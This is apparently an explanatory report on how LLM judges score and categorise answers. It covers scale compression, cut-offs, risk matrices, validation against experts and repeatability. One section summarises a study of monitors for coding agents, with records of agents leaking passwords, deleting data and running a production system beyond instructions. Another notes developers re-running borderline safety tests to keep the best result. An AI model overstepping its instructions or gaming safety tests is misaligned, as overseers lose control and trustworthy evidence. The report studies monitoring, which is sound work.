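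Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found this pattern in a test for cognitive impairment. People draw a clock face, and clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that clinicians scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 they scored 5. It was within one level of the clinicians in 92 per cent of cases, but that measure counts these one-level errors as agreement.

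Some of this is unavoidable, because an error at the end of a scale can only go inwards. But 26 per cent of the scores from a model the researchers had trained on clock drawings erred towards the middle, compared with 34 per cent of GPT-5's. GPT-5 also gave the top score to 26 drawings that should have scored 4 and to only 22 that should have scored 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can give the top score but tends not to. The pattern looks at least as much like a failure to tell 4s from 5s, since a judge that only compressed the scale would still give more 5s to the better drawings. The distinction matters because stretching the scores out can correct compression but cannot separate cases the judge has confused.

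Compression is also easy to overestimate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks on a 1,000-point scale, and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. But some essays reach the top fifth partly because their marker was generous, and any second marker would tend to score them lower. The audit therefore used four sets of English essays with two human marks each, sorted them by the first mark and compared the judges with the second. Compression was clear in two sets, absent from one and reversed in the last. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a related pattern: the judges were too severe at every level, but more so at the top. On average, Gemini scored 0.59 levels too low in the lowest band and 1.09 too low in the highest.

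Rounding causes a different kind of bunching. If the judge rounds every score to the nearest ten, answers that should score 45 to 49 all become 50 and move from moderate to high. This affects 5 per cent of evenly spaced cases. Rounding causes no errors at the 25 and 75 cut-offs, because they fall halfway between multiples of ten. The wording of the rule also matters, because a tenth of all answers now score exactly 50. They go to the reviewer if the rule is "50 or more" but to the archive if it is "more than 50". Raising the cut-off from 51 to 59 would change nothing, because no rounded score falls between 50 and 60.

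LLM judges can use far fewer scores than the scale allows. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which used essays from the Thai bar exam, markers could award half points, but all 15 of the cross-graded scores from Claude Haiku 4.5 were either 3.5 or 7.5. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses. Any pass mark from 4 to 7.5 would have produced the same results, and a pass mark of 8 would have failed everyone. The bunching also depends on the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the numerical range moved 14.2 per cent of scores by more than 10 points in 100.

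### Crowded cut-offs and rare categories

The formula contains f, so the same judge makes more mistakes when many cases lie near the cut-off. Suppose the expert scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and s is still 8. The judge puts 15.6 per cent of cases on the wrong side of a cut-off at 50, but only 4.8 per cent on the wrong side of a cut-off at 75. The correlation between judge and experts is 0.88 at both cut-offs.

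Automated scores often cluster close together. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated chatbot answers from 1 to 10. Answers that people had preferred often scored above 8, but those they had rejected scored only slightly lower, and ties were frequent. With a cut-off at 8 or 9, a one-point change in the judges' scores could put a large share of the answers in a different category.

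The cut-off at 75 is not necessarily the safer one, even though the judge makes few errors there. Of 1,000 answers from the normal distribution above, 48 truly belong in the critical category. The judge correctly labels 35 of these as critical and misses 13, more than a quarter. It also labels 36 other answers as critical, so about half of its 71 critical labels are wrong.

This happens because far more answers lie just below 75 than just above it, so random errors push more answers up than down. This imbalance also limits the use of JCGM's formula, which assumes that the inspector knows little beforehand. The formula gives an answer that scores exactly 75 a 50 per cent chance of deserving the label, but here the chance is only 22 per cent. The imbalance was milder in Rudner's exam, where about 59 per cent of candidates deserved to pass. The exam misclassified 8.5 per cent of those who deserved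 to pass and 15.8 per cent of those who deserved to fail.

### The maximum of several scores

A judge may score several aspects of an answer separately, such as its severity, accuracy, detail and ease of use. The company must combine these sub-scores before it applies a cut-off. Averaging them cancels some of the random error, but taking the maximum tends to make the combined score too high, because the highest sub-score is usually one with an upward error.

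Suppose an answer deserves 45 on each of four aspects, which makes it moderate, and each sub-score has an independent error with s = 8. The average has a standard deviation of only 4, and it reaches 50 with a probability of 11 per cent. A single sub-score would reach 50 with a probability of 27 per cent. The maximum reaches 50 unless all four scores stay below it:

1 − Φ(5/8)⁴ = 1 − 0.734⁴ = 0.71

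The maximum is 8 points too high on average, so the company would send most such answers to the reviewer even though none of the four sub-scores has an offset.

The maximum is still the right rule if one serious aspect is enough to make an answer dangerous. An answer that deserves 80 for severity and 20 for every other aspect averages 35, which would send it to the archive. But the maximum needs its own cut-off, because one that experts chose for single scores or averages will be too low.

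How much the maximum rises also depends on how independent the errors are. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that sub-scores from a single model call partly reflect one overall impression, and that scoring each in a separate call roughly halved this overlap. Separate calls are useful for assessing each aspect, but they probably raise the maximum further.

Repeating a test until it gives the desired result has the same effect. In Rudner's exam, a candidate who ought to fail has a 15.8 per cent chance of passing on a single attempt. With three independent attempts, the chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.842³, or about 40 per cent. (The paper gives 42.8 per cent, apparently because of an error in the last term.) A developer that re-ran a borderline safety test and kept the best result would have the same advantage.

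### What cutting a scale costs

Medical statisticians have objected to cut-offs for decades, mainly because of their effect on research. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, found that splitting a measurement into two groups causes "a considerable loss of power", which is the chance of detecting a real effect. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, estimated that splitting at the median loses as much power as throwing away a third of the data. On that estimate, an evaluator who tests a new safeguard by counting answers above and below the median would need about 1,500 answers to get the same power as 1,000 scores would give.

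Like the company's labels, a split hides how much the cases within a group differ. In a study of liver disease, a model that kept patients' bilirubin levels as numbers explained 31 per cent more of the variability than one that split them at the median. Altman and Royston concede that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. Using more bands therefore preserves more information, although it lowers exact agreement.

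Choosing the cut-off after seeing the results is worse. Researchers sometimes try many cut-offs and keep the one that gives the most striking difference, which exaggerates the effect. In *Categorising continuous variables*, a letter criticising such a study, Altman (1991) insists that researchers specify their groups without examining the data. The same objection would apply to a developer that set its cut-off after learning its new model's score, and the developer would have a stronger motive than researchers to choose a favourable cut-off.

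Combining two sets of categories creates a further problem. A *risk matrix* is a table with frequency bands along one side, severity bands along the other, and a priority level in each cell. According to *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10 per cent. It can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

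Binning can give a hazard with lower expected harm a higher priority. Suppose a risk matrix divides probability and severity, each from 0 to 1, into three equal bands numbered 1 to 3, and multiplies the band numbers to get a priority. A hazard with a probability of 0.34 and a severity of 0.34 falls in band 2 on both, so its priority is 4. Another with a probability of 0.95 and a severity of 0.32 falls in bands 3 and 1, so its priority is 3. The expected harm, probability times severity, is 0.12 for the first hazard and 0.30 for the second. The ranking is reversed even though no judge made an error, because the matrix treats 0.34 and 0.66 as equal and multiplying the bands compounds the loss of information. An organisation that has both numbers should multiply them before sorting the result into categories.

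### What categories are good for

These critics still see a use for categories. Altman and Royston note that labels such as "hypertensive" help doctors treat patients. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, a guide for cancer researchers, states that categories are needed for making decisions but not for statistical analysis. A nurse or a content reviewer can act on a label without knowing how the scores are distributed, and can explain it to the person it affects.

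A category also lets an organisation commit in advance to how it will act. JCGM describes inspectors as working from a decision rule set and stated beforehand, including how it allows for uncertainty. With only a score, people can agree that 58 is worrying but still argue, close to a launch date, about whether it is worrying enough to act on. Some decisions in developers' frameworks, such as whether to release a model's weights, are also all or nothing.

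Thresholds also have a statistical defence when outcomes are rare. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* (2026), a study of a coronary care unit, argues that a continuous model can be unstable when there are few events to fit it to, and that thresholds fixed in advance on clinical grounds are then a reasonable compromise. This argument applies fairly well to severe harm from AI, because nobody has enough cases to fit a curve relating score to outcome. However, a cut-off chosen for lack of data is no better supported by evidence than the curve would have been, and the compromise only avoids a false impression of precision.

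These arguments support a cut-off only where an action changes. The tenants' company archives both low and moderate answers, so its cut-off at 25 does not affect what happens to an answer. Random error changes 19 per cent of labels, and about a third of those changes are between the low and moderate bands. Merging the two bands would raise exact agreement from 81 to 87 per cent without changing how any answer is handled.

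## Studies that compare automated scores with expert ratings

The calculations so far have treated a judge's error as a constant shift plus random noise of the same size everywhere on the scale. Researchers can test this assumption by having people score the same items as the judge. In the comparison with the most detailed error data, the shift varied widely.

### Chemical and biological misuse

Jin and colleagues asked three specialists in chemical and biological safety to score 50 conversations and 50 single answers from the models under test. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored the same items. The specialists' sheets omitted the models' names and the judge's scores.

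In the conversations, a simulated user pressed a model for dangerous information over five rounds. The raters scored how well the model resisted, giving up to 25 points for each of four aspects, and a higher total meant a safer model. The single answers came from models that had complied with a hazardous question. The raters scored these out of 100 for how complete and usable the content was, and a higher total meant more harm.

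The specialists agreed closely with one another, with an intraclass correlation (the version that counts differences in level) of 0.91 for the conversations and 0.85 for the answers. The judge ranked the items in broadly the same order as the specialists' average scores, with Spearman correlations of 0.78 for the conversations and 0.63 for the answers. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 50 items of each kind, and the 95 per cent interval for the answers runs from 0.38 to 0.79. However, the intraclass correlation between the judge and the specialists was only 0.51 for both kinds. Much of the shortfall came from the offsets mentioned earlier, which were +23.8 points on the conversations and +18.4 on the answers.

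The judge also labelled each conversation safe, borderline or unsafe. The offset differed greatly between these labels, so subtracting a constant from the scores would not fully correct them. The last column of the table shows the offset that would remain after subtracting 23.8 points from every score.

| Judge's label | Conversations | Average offset | Offset after subtracting 23.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
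| Safe | 31 | +17 | −7 |
| Borderline | 11 | +31 | +7 |
| Unsafe | 8 | +40 | +16 |

The subtraction would bring the average error over all 50 conversations to zero. However, for the conversations that the judge labeled unsafe, which most need attention, the adjusted scores would still understate the danger by 16 points relative to the specialists' ratings. For those it labeled safe, they would overstate the danger by 7 points.

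Sorting the conversations by the judge's own label does not explain this pattern. Some conversations are labeled "unsafe" partly because the judge was too harsh on them, and a harsh judge gives low scores for resistance. This should have made the offset smaller in the unsafe group than elsewhere, but it was larger. The exact size of the offset is uncertain because the group has only eight conversations.

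When Jin and colleagues instead grouped the items by the specialists' majority label, the median offset rose from +3.5 for safe conversations to +46.0 for unsafe ones, but fell from +31.7 for safe answers to +2.3 for unsafe ones. The judge's scores for unsafe answers were therefore nearly right, and subtracting 18.4 points from every score would make a typical one about 16 points too low. Any useful correction would have to vary across the scale, which is a matter for calibration.

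Individual scores also varied widely around these averages. The limits of agreement ran from −28 to +75 for the conversations and from −14 to +50 for the answers. Even with the average offset removed, a conversation's score could be 50 points too high or too low, which is two bands on the tenants' company's scale. This variation matters less for the team's own use of the judge, because each model's resistance score is an average over 298 conversations. But averaging doesn't remove the effect of the varying offset. The judge overrates the worst conversations most, so the averages probably understate the real difference between a weak model and a strong one.

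The judge's labels agreed moderately with the specialists' labels on 49 conversations (kappa = 0.52, compared with 0.71 among the specialists). For the answers, kappa among the specialists was 0.68, but the judge gave no labels.

The judge assigns its label separately from the total score, so these kappas do not show what would happen if an organisation applied a cut-off to the scores. In one published example, the judge gave a conversation 54 points and labelled it unsafe, although 54 is close to the specialists' average of 59 across all 50 conversations. If an organisation set a cut-off of 50 based on the specialists' scores and applied it to the judge's, this conversation would pass despite the judge's unsafe label.

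The size of the offset depends partly on who was on the panel. One specialist gave lower marks than the other two on both scales, scored in steps of five and never used the top of the scale for the answers. When the researchers stretched this specialist's harm scores to cover the full range, the offset on the answers fell from 18.4 to 15.4 points. The judge scored higher than each of the three specialists, by 14 to 24 points on the answers and 20 to 31 points on the conversations, so the direction of the error did not depend on which specialist was used for comparison.

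GPT-4o-mini is also a small and fairly old model. A newer judge might do better, and the figure of 23.8 points should not be used to correct another judge's scores. Studies of any judge should report the offset separately for each category, because the overall average here hid errors of +17 and +40.

### Policy documents

Semitsu and colleagues compared policy documents on a much coarser scale, from 0 to 5 under each of 15 headings. The three researchers rated two pairs of documents. Both pairs included the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, which was compared with the White House's 2023 order on AI in one pair and the White House's 2025 action plan in the other.

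The models' scores differed from the researchers' by an average of 1 to 2 points. In the published ratings, pairs of researchers differed from each other by an average of 0.8 points. Giving every heading a 2, regardless of the document, would have produced an average difference from the researchers of 1.1 points, or 1.2 points if every score had been a 3. On this measure, the five language models did little or no better than a fixed guess in the middle of the scale.

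If the models ranked the headings well, a reader could still use their scores to find the headings on which two documents differ most. But Semitsu and colleagues report no rank correlation, so the study shows a difference in level but provides no evidence that the models rank the headings well.

The test also covers only scoring, the last step of the procedure. ChatGPT-5.2 had already extracted the relevant activities from each document and assigned them to headings. The researchers worked from these extracts and from a summary of each document and a comparison, both written by a model. If the extraction missed a passage about data quality, for example, the researchers and the models would both have scored that heading without it. Even perfect agreement would therefore not have shown that the scores were accurate for the full documents.

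The study attributes the gap in level to the models' instructions, which included neither detailed scoring criteria nor worked examples. This is plausible, but the researchers worked from much the same six short labels and still agreed more closely with one another than the models did with them. Clearer criteria might well help the models, and would probably help the human raters too. A sensible next test would use independent readings of the full documents and report both the order and the direction of the errors.

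### Images, requests and answers

A rank correlation summarises how well a judge orders all its cases, but a cut-off has to separate cases with similar scores. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far apart two scores must be before people agree that one item is riskier than the other. Its classifier gives images, users' requests about images and a chatbot's answers a risk score from 0 to 100.

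The researchers selected 600 pairs of items with score gaps of different sizes. Five annotators, whom the paper does not describe as experts, chose the riskier item in each pair or called the two equal. The most common choice became the reference.

| Gap between the two scores | People chose the higher-scored item | People called them equal | People chose the lower-scored item |
|---|---|---|---|
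| Less than 5 | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| 5 to less than 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| 15 to less than 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 30 to less than 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

When the classifier's two scores were closest, people agreed with its order in about a third of pairs. Excluding pairs that people rated equal, they agreed with it 55 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. They rarely disagreed with it when the scores were at least 15 points apart.

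These results are compatible with a high overall correlation, because two randomly chosen items usually have very different scores. But they make a cut-off harder to defend, because people would often see no difference between an item just above it and one just below, or would consider the lower-scored one riskier.

In a separate test, the five annotators sorted 600 other items into five levels of risk. The classifier's level matched their most common choice for 59.8 per cent of items and was within one level of it for 91.7 per cent. Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.81.

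Wang and colleagues do not report how often the annotators agreed on these items. If the five often disagreed, some of the classifier's errors may be cases where the level it assigned was as defensible as theirs. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how close 59.8 per cent is to the best possible result.

The classifier looked better on the researchers' own benchmark, where it matched the exact level of 71.5 per cent of items. Other AI models had labelled that benchmark, and when people checked labels made in the same way, they agreed with only 52.5 per cent of them. Relying on the benchmark alone would overestimate the classifier's agreement with people by about 12 percentage points. The classifier still agreed with people more often than the labels it had learned from did, probably because some labelling errors averaged out in training.

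The labels for requests and answers measure how confident one can be that an item is unsafe, which is different from how much harm it could do. The researchers combined the results of three existing safety classifiers. An item reached the top level if all three classified it as unsafe and the bottom level if all three classified it as safe, while the levels in between stood for various kinds of disagreement. A crude insult that all three flagged would therefore be placed at a higher level than an obscure but lethal instruction that one of them missed.

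The three classifiers' combined verdicts matched human judgement to some extent. In an earlier check of the labels, annotators agreed with the labels' ordering in 61.8 per cent of pairs one level apart and 80.2 per cent of pairs further apart. But these annotators were comparing risk, and the study did not ask them to separate the probability that an item was unsafe from its severity.

The best cut-off also depended on which human labels the score was compared with. To test the classifier on other labelled collections, Wang and colleagues converted its score into a verdict of safe or unsafe, using cut-offs chosen on validation data. For the same classifier on the same scale, the cut-off was 65 for a collection that OpenAI had labelled for content moderation and 20 for several others, so no single number could have represented "unsafe" for all of them. The collections presumably differed in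 what their labellers had counted as unsafe and in how many unsafe items they contained.

### Essays, biology and harmful requests

The same model can also be a good or a bad judge depending on its instructions. For RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of instructing a judge, with five language models in that role. They used four collections that people had already graded:

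- 235 school essays, each graded from 1 to 6 by two or three experts
- 48 answers to specialised biology questions, each graded by three biologists with doctorates
- 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, each graded from 0 to 6 by one biologist
- 596 responses to harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test, each graded by three people

The researchers measured the mean absolute error as a share of the scale, so an error of 0.10 is a tenth of the distance from the lowest grade to the highest. The simplest method, which puts the graders' rubric into a single prompt, was the most accurate overall. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this method's error was 0.13 on the essays, 0.12 on the biology answers, 0.04 on the agents' records and 0.10 on the responses to harmful requests.

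More elaborate instructions often made the judge worse. On the harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.10 to 0.24 when the researchers split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, to 0.44 when a model rewrote the rubric in more detail, and to 0.47 when software optimised the prompt against synthetic examples. The judge model and the responses stayed the same. A validation result therefore applies to a model together with its instructions, and an organisation that edits its rubric needs to validate the judge again.

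With the optimised prompt, four of the five models had exactly the same error on the agents' records, 0.188, and the same results when compared with a baseline judge. The prompt had probably led all four to give the same scores, perhaps even a single grade for every record. An average error of less than a fifth of the scale might look respectable on its own, so it helps, as with the policy documents, to compare it with the error a judge could achieve without reading the material.

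Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with people who had no special expertise. Three administrative assistants together graded 141 of the essays, and three research assistants with little training in biology graded all 48 biology answers. After an adjustment for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than the assistants' on the essays. Its 1.5-point advantage on the biology answers could have been due to chance. The researchers estimate that GPT-4.1 cost about 1,500 times less. This is a strong argument for using GPT-4.1 when the realistic alternative is untrained staff, but a weaker one for replacing the biologists who supplied the reference grades.

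An average error does not show how many cases would end up in the wrong category. The HarmBench responses were graded from 0 to 3, so an average error of 0.10 could mean that three responses in ten were one point out, which would be tolerable in most uses. It could also mean that the judge had confused outright refusals with full compliance in one response in ten.

The HarmBench grades have the same ambiguity as the levels in *SafeAtlas-VL*. Each of the three people gave a response 0 or 1, and the researchers added the votes. A total of 1 shows only that one person considered the response harmful, and that person may have considered it extremely harmful, yet the researchers interpret the middle values as partial compliance with a harmful request. A judge that gave such a response 3 would be off by two points but could still be right about the danger.

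The judges in this study were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, their smaller versions and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer models have since overtaken all of them, and the researchers did not test any models that reason at length before answering. Their advice to start with a simple rubric may not hold for such models. Their other recommendation, to check a judge against domain experts before using it, applies to any model.

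### When the experts disagree

All these studies treat human ratings as the standard, but Dev and colleagues warn that human graders make errors, and suggest that incorrect reference grades may already be hiding further improvements in the best judges. A disagreement between a judge and an expert does not by itself show which of them is wrong.

How serious this objection is depends on how well the experts agree, which varies widely. The specialists in chemical and biological safety had intraclass correlations of 0.91 and 0.85. A 2026 study of expert ratings in mental health found a pooled intraclass correlation of 0.27, meaning that only about a quarter of the variance in the ratings came from real differences between the cases.

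If disagreement between experts is purely random, a perfect judge, which always gives the average score of a very large expert panel, would have a correlation with any one expert equal to the square root of the intraclass correlation. That is 0.92 at the level of agreement found for the chemical and biological answers, but only 0.52 at the level found in mental health. A judge that had a correlation of 0.5 with one expert would therefore be almost perfect in mental health but poor on the chemical and biological answers.

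Jin and colleagues state that a judge cannot track the experts' consensus more closely than the experts track each other. This is a useful warning, but it is too strict, because an average of several experts is more reliable than any one of them. If r is the intraclass correlation for a single rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the chemical and biological answers, the average rating of three specialists has a reliability of 0.95, so a perfect judge could reach a correlation of about 0.97 with it. The actual judge reached 0.63. The specialists' disagreements are much too small to explain the difference, so most of it must be the judge's own error.

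With a correlation of 0.27 between experts, the average of three experts' ratings has a reliability of only 0.53, and it would take 25 experts to reach 0.90. If an automated judge agrees poorly with three such experts, the judge may be bad or the experts' average may be too noisy to tell, so an evaluator who ignores this noise could reject a good judge. Given the chemical and biological results, however, expert disagreement can't excuse every judge that performs poorly.

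An automated judge can therefore be checked against different things in different fields. In the chemical and biological study, the specialists' average is a sound reference for both the ranking and the level of the total scores. The exception is the component for how far an answer goes beyond public knowledge. The specialists ranked the answers similarly on this component, but their individual averages were 4.4, 4.1 and 9.8 out of 25, so they provide a reference for the ranking but hardly any for the level.

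For the policy documents, the researchers' ratings can show whether a model compares two summaries as a person would, but testing the whole procedure would require people who had read the documents. The annotators in *SafeAtlas-VL* provide a good check on large differences in risk but a poor one on small differences, where they often called the two items equal.

Only one biologist graded each record of the agents' attempts to order DNA, so there is no way to separate the automated judge's errors from the biologist's. But part of the grade concerns facts, such as whether the agent completed the order, which an evaluator could check in the supplier's system.

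There are fewer facts of this kind in mental health, and adding more experts might not solve the problem. Averaging reduces random errors, but experts may also disagree because they have different standards. Suppose half of a panel wants a chatbot to direct a distressed user to emergency services immediately, while the other half wants it to keep the user talking. An answer that directs the user to emergency services would get high marks from one half and low marks from the other, so its average would be a middling mark that neither half thinks it deserves.

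An organisation can respond by choosing one of the standards, writing it down and checking the judge against raters trained to apply it. This would show whether the judge follows the standard, but the organisation would have to justify the standard itself separately. Asking narrower questions can also help. Agreement varied widely between criteria in the psychosis study, so an evaluator might reasonably automate the criteria with the highest kappas and leave those with the lowest to people.

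If the organisation would rather not choose between the standards, it can ask the judge to estimate what share of clinicians would send a conversation to a reviewer. If two of five would, an estimate of 40 per cent is correct, even though it matches no individual clinician's verdict. The organisation still has to decide what share is enough to call in a reviewer, but it can make that decision openly instead of hiding it in an average.

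## Tests that vary the automated judge, the scale and the repetition

Researchers can learn something about an automated judge without expert ratings by rescoring the same cases. They can use a different model, ask for scores on a different scale, run the same judge again or translate the text first. If a case then changes category, the change comes from the scoring process.

Such a test also gives a minimum for the error rate. If two judges label 20 per cent of cases differently, at least one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so the worse judge is wrong at least 10 per cent of the time. The test gives no maximum, because two judges that agree on every case may make the same mistakes, and a judge that scored every tenant's question at 58 would pass any test of repeatability.

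### Sixteen judges and the same records

In July 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that builds monitors for AI agents, published *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring*, which compared sixteen models as judges. A model inserted failures, including leaked passwords, unauthorised deletions and security holes, into real sessions in which an AI agent wrote software. The judges then scored the resulting 2,904 records from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm). Each judge knew which type of failure to grade, but not what had been inserted or where.

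Claude Opus 4.8's ranking of the records agreed best with the reference severities (Spearman correlation 0.90). GPT-5.5's scores were closest to those severities, with a mean absolute error of 0.90 points. Averaged over the nine possible cut-offs on this scale, GPT-5.5 would therefore put 0.90/9, or 10 per cent, of the records on the wrong side of the cut-off.

The models also differed in how severely they scored. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high scores and the Claude models low ones. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored higher than most, but at or below the reference on average. Apollo Research illustrates the differences with two records. In the first, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran the full production system, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In the second, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file after correctly noting that tokens of this type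 are public by design.

| Judge | Production run (reference 8) | Public token (reference 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

If scores of 5 or more go to a reviewer, all seven judges except Sonnet 4.6 escalate the production run. With a cut-off of 7, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two GPT models escalate it. An organisation that replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 to get a better ranking, but left its cut-off at 7, would no longer escalate the run. Lowering the cut-off to 5 would escalate it again without escalating the token.

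No cut-off could separate the two records for Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5, because each model gave both records the same score. Sonnet 4.6 detected that the agent had exceeded its instructions in the production run, but discounted this because the fix was correct and the run finished without errors. Its score reflects a different standard for what counts as serious. Apollo Research picked the two records to show how judges differ, so they don't indicate how often judges disagree.

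The differences in severity were not always constant, either. Some models scored minor failures too high and serious ones too low. A single judge's mean absolute error could also vary by up to about 0.9 points between types of failure. Deletions were the easiest to score for nearly every judge, and ignored instructions were the hardest for most. The average over all five types would therefore be of little use to an organisation that worries mainly about ignored instructions.

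All the comparisons with a reference share a weakness that Apollo Research calls circularity. Other language models produced the reference severities, working in several stages and with knowledge of the inserted failure, so a judge does well by agreeing with those models, whether or not they are right. The researchers adjusted the procedure until it matched their own intuitions in 99 of 100 records they reviewed by hand. This is some reassurance, but scores from independent experts who hadn't seen the models' answers would be a stronger check. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 correlated more closely with each other (0.93) than any judge did with the reference, which could mean that they share a bias or that the reference contains errors. The spread of scores from 2 to 7 for the production run doesn't depend on the reference.

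### Changing the scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the same judges and varied the scoring scale. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six public test collections, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with fractions allowed on each. The researchers then compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average, using an intraclass correlation that counts a consistent gap between the two as disagreement.

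| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxic language (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

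Model scores matched human scores most closely on the 0 to 5 scale, overall and on four of the six collections, but the differences between scales were small. The average gap between human and model scores was 11.1 per cent of the range on the 0 to 5 scale, 12.2 per cent on 0 to 10 and 11.5 per cent on 0 to 100. Agreement varied far more with the type of task. On the 0 to 5 scale, it ran from 0.517 for chatbot answers to 0.905 for sentence similarity.

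Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison for two of the models at four settings of *temperature*, which controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of words. Their figures only partly support their conclusion that the choice of scale matters more than this randomness. Gemini's agreement with people on the 0 to 100 scale was 0.704 at one temperature and 0.784 at the next, a larger difference than the 0.048 between the best and worst scales overall. The 0 to 5 scale came first or joint first in six of the eight comparisons, so it is a sensible default, but an organisation with a working 0 to 100 scale has little reason to replace it.

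The study also can't show how many categories to use, because the raters could give fractions. A score of 3.4 was possible even on the shortest scale, so the experiment tested only the range of the numbers. A judge limited to six whole numbers might behave quite differently.

A model's scores on one scale did not always convert neatly to another. Li and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured how well they agreed across the three scales. Agreement averaged 0.949 on toxic language but 0.740 on chatbot answers, where it was only 0.479 for one small model, Mistral-7B. A company that moves from a 5-point to a 100-point scale therefore can't assume that a cut-off of 3 becomes 60, and needs to check by scoring a set of cases on both scales.

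### Running the same judge again

A judge may give the same text a different score on a second run, even when the scale is unchanged. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The typical standard deviation of an answer's five scores was 0.07 at a temperature of 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The rank correlation between the average scores and the intended level of sycophancy was about 0.88 at all three temperatures.

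The rank correlation therefore did not show that individual scores had become much less stable. It was unlikely to, because it was calculated from averages of five runs and the answers came from three widely separated levels. At a temperature of 1, an answer whose scores average one point above a cut-off would fall below it in about 16 per cent of single runs.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation. Earlier studies reviewed by Norman and colleagues found the same verdict on more than 95 per cent of repeat runs at 0, but on as few as 70 per cent at 1. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) had 11 models judge which of two answers was safer, with the temperature at 0. Repeat runs gave almost identical results for eight models and differed by 3.1 to 5.7 per cent for the other three. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) reran a safety judge three times and also found very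 little variation, but it appears to have compared average scores for each tested model, and changes in the scores of individual answers can cancel out in an average.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports the least favourable figures. Yagubyan asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6 per cent of the runs differed from the judge's most common verdict on the same question. The median was only 4 to 6 per cent, because the verdicts were nearly evenly split on a few questions and hardly varied on many others. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers, which the judges scored at 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so the test resembles a set of cases that all lie near a cut-off.

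Some of these changes may not be random, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, and a judge that favours whichever answer comes first would change its verdict with the order. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that even a strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7 per cent of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Yagubyan calculates that a majority vote over 11 runs would match the verdict from all 50 runs 95 per cent of the time. Such a vote makes the verdict repeatable, but it doesn't correct an error the judge makes in most runs, such as misinterpreting the question.

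### Other languages and other criteria

A judge should give the same label to an answer and to a faithful translation of it. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with six judges and 356 prompts (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*). Of the prompts, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for decisions about people, and 56 concerned violence, crime and similar dangers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and Google Translate turned each English exchange into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each exchange, including whether the answer was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it gave warnings.

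The researchers measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of raters. On violence and crime, the judges' alpha for safety ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French. For the advice questions it was between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language, although any two judges gave the same label 74 to 79 per cent of the time. (The French and Farsi results for the advice questions are identical to the last digit, which is probably a copying error.)

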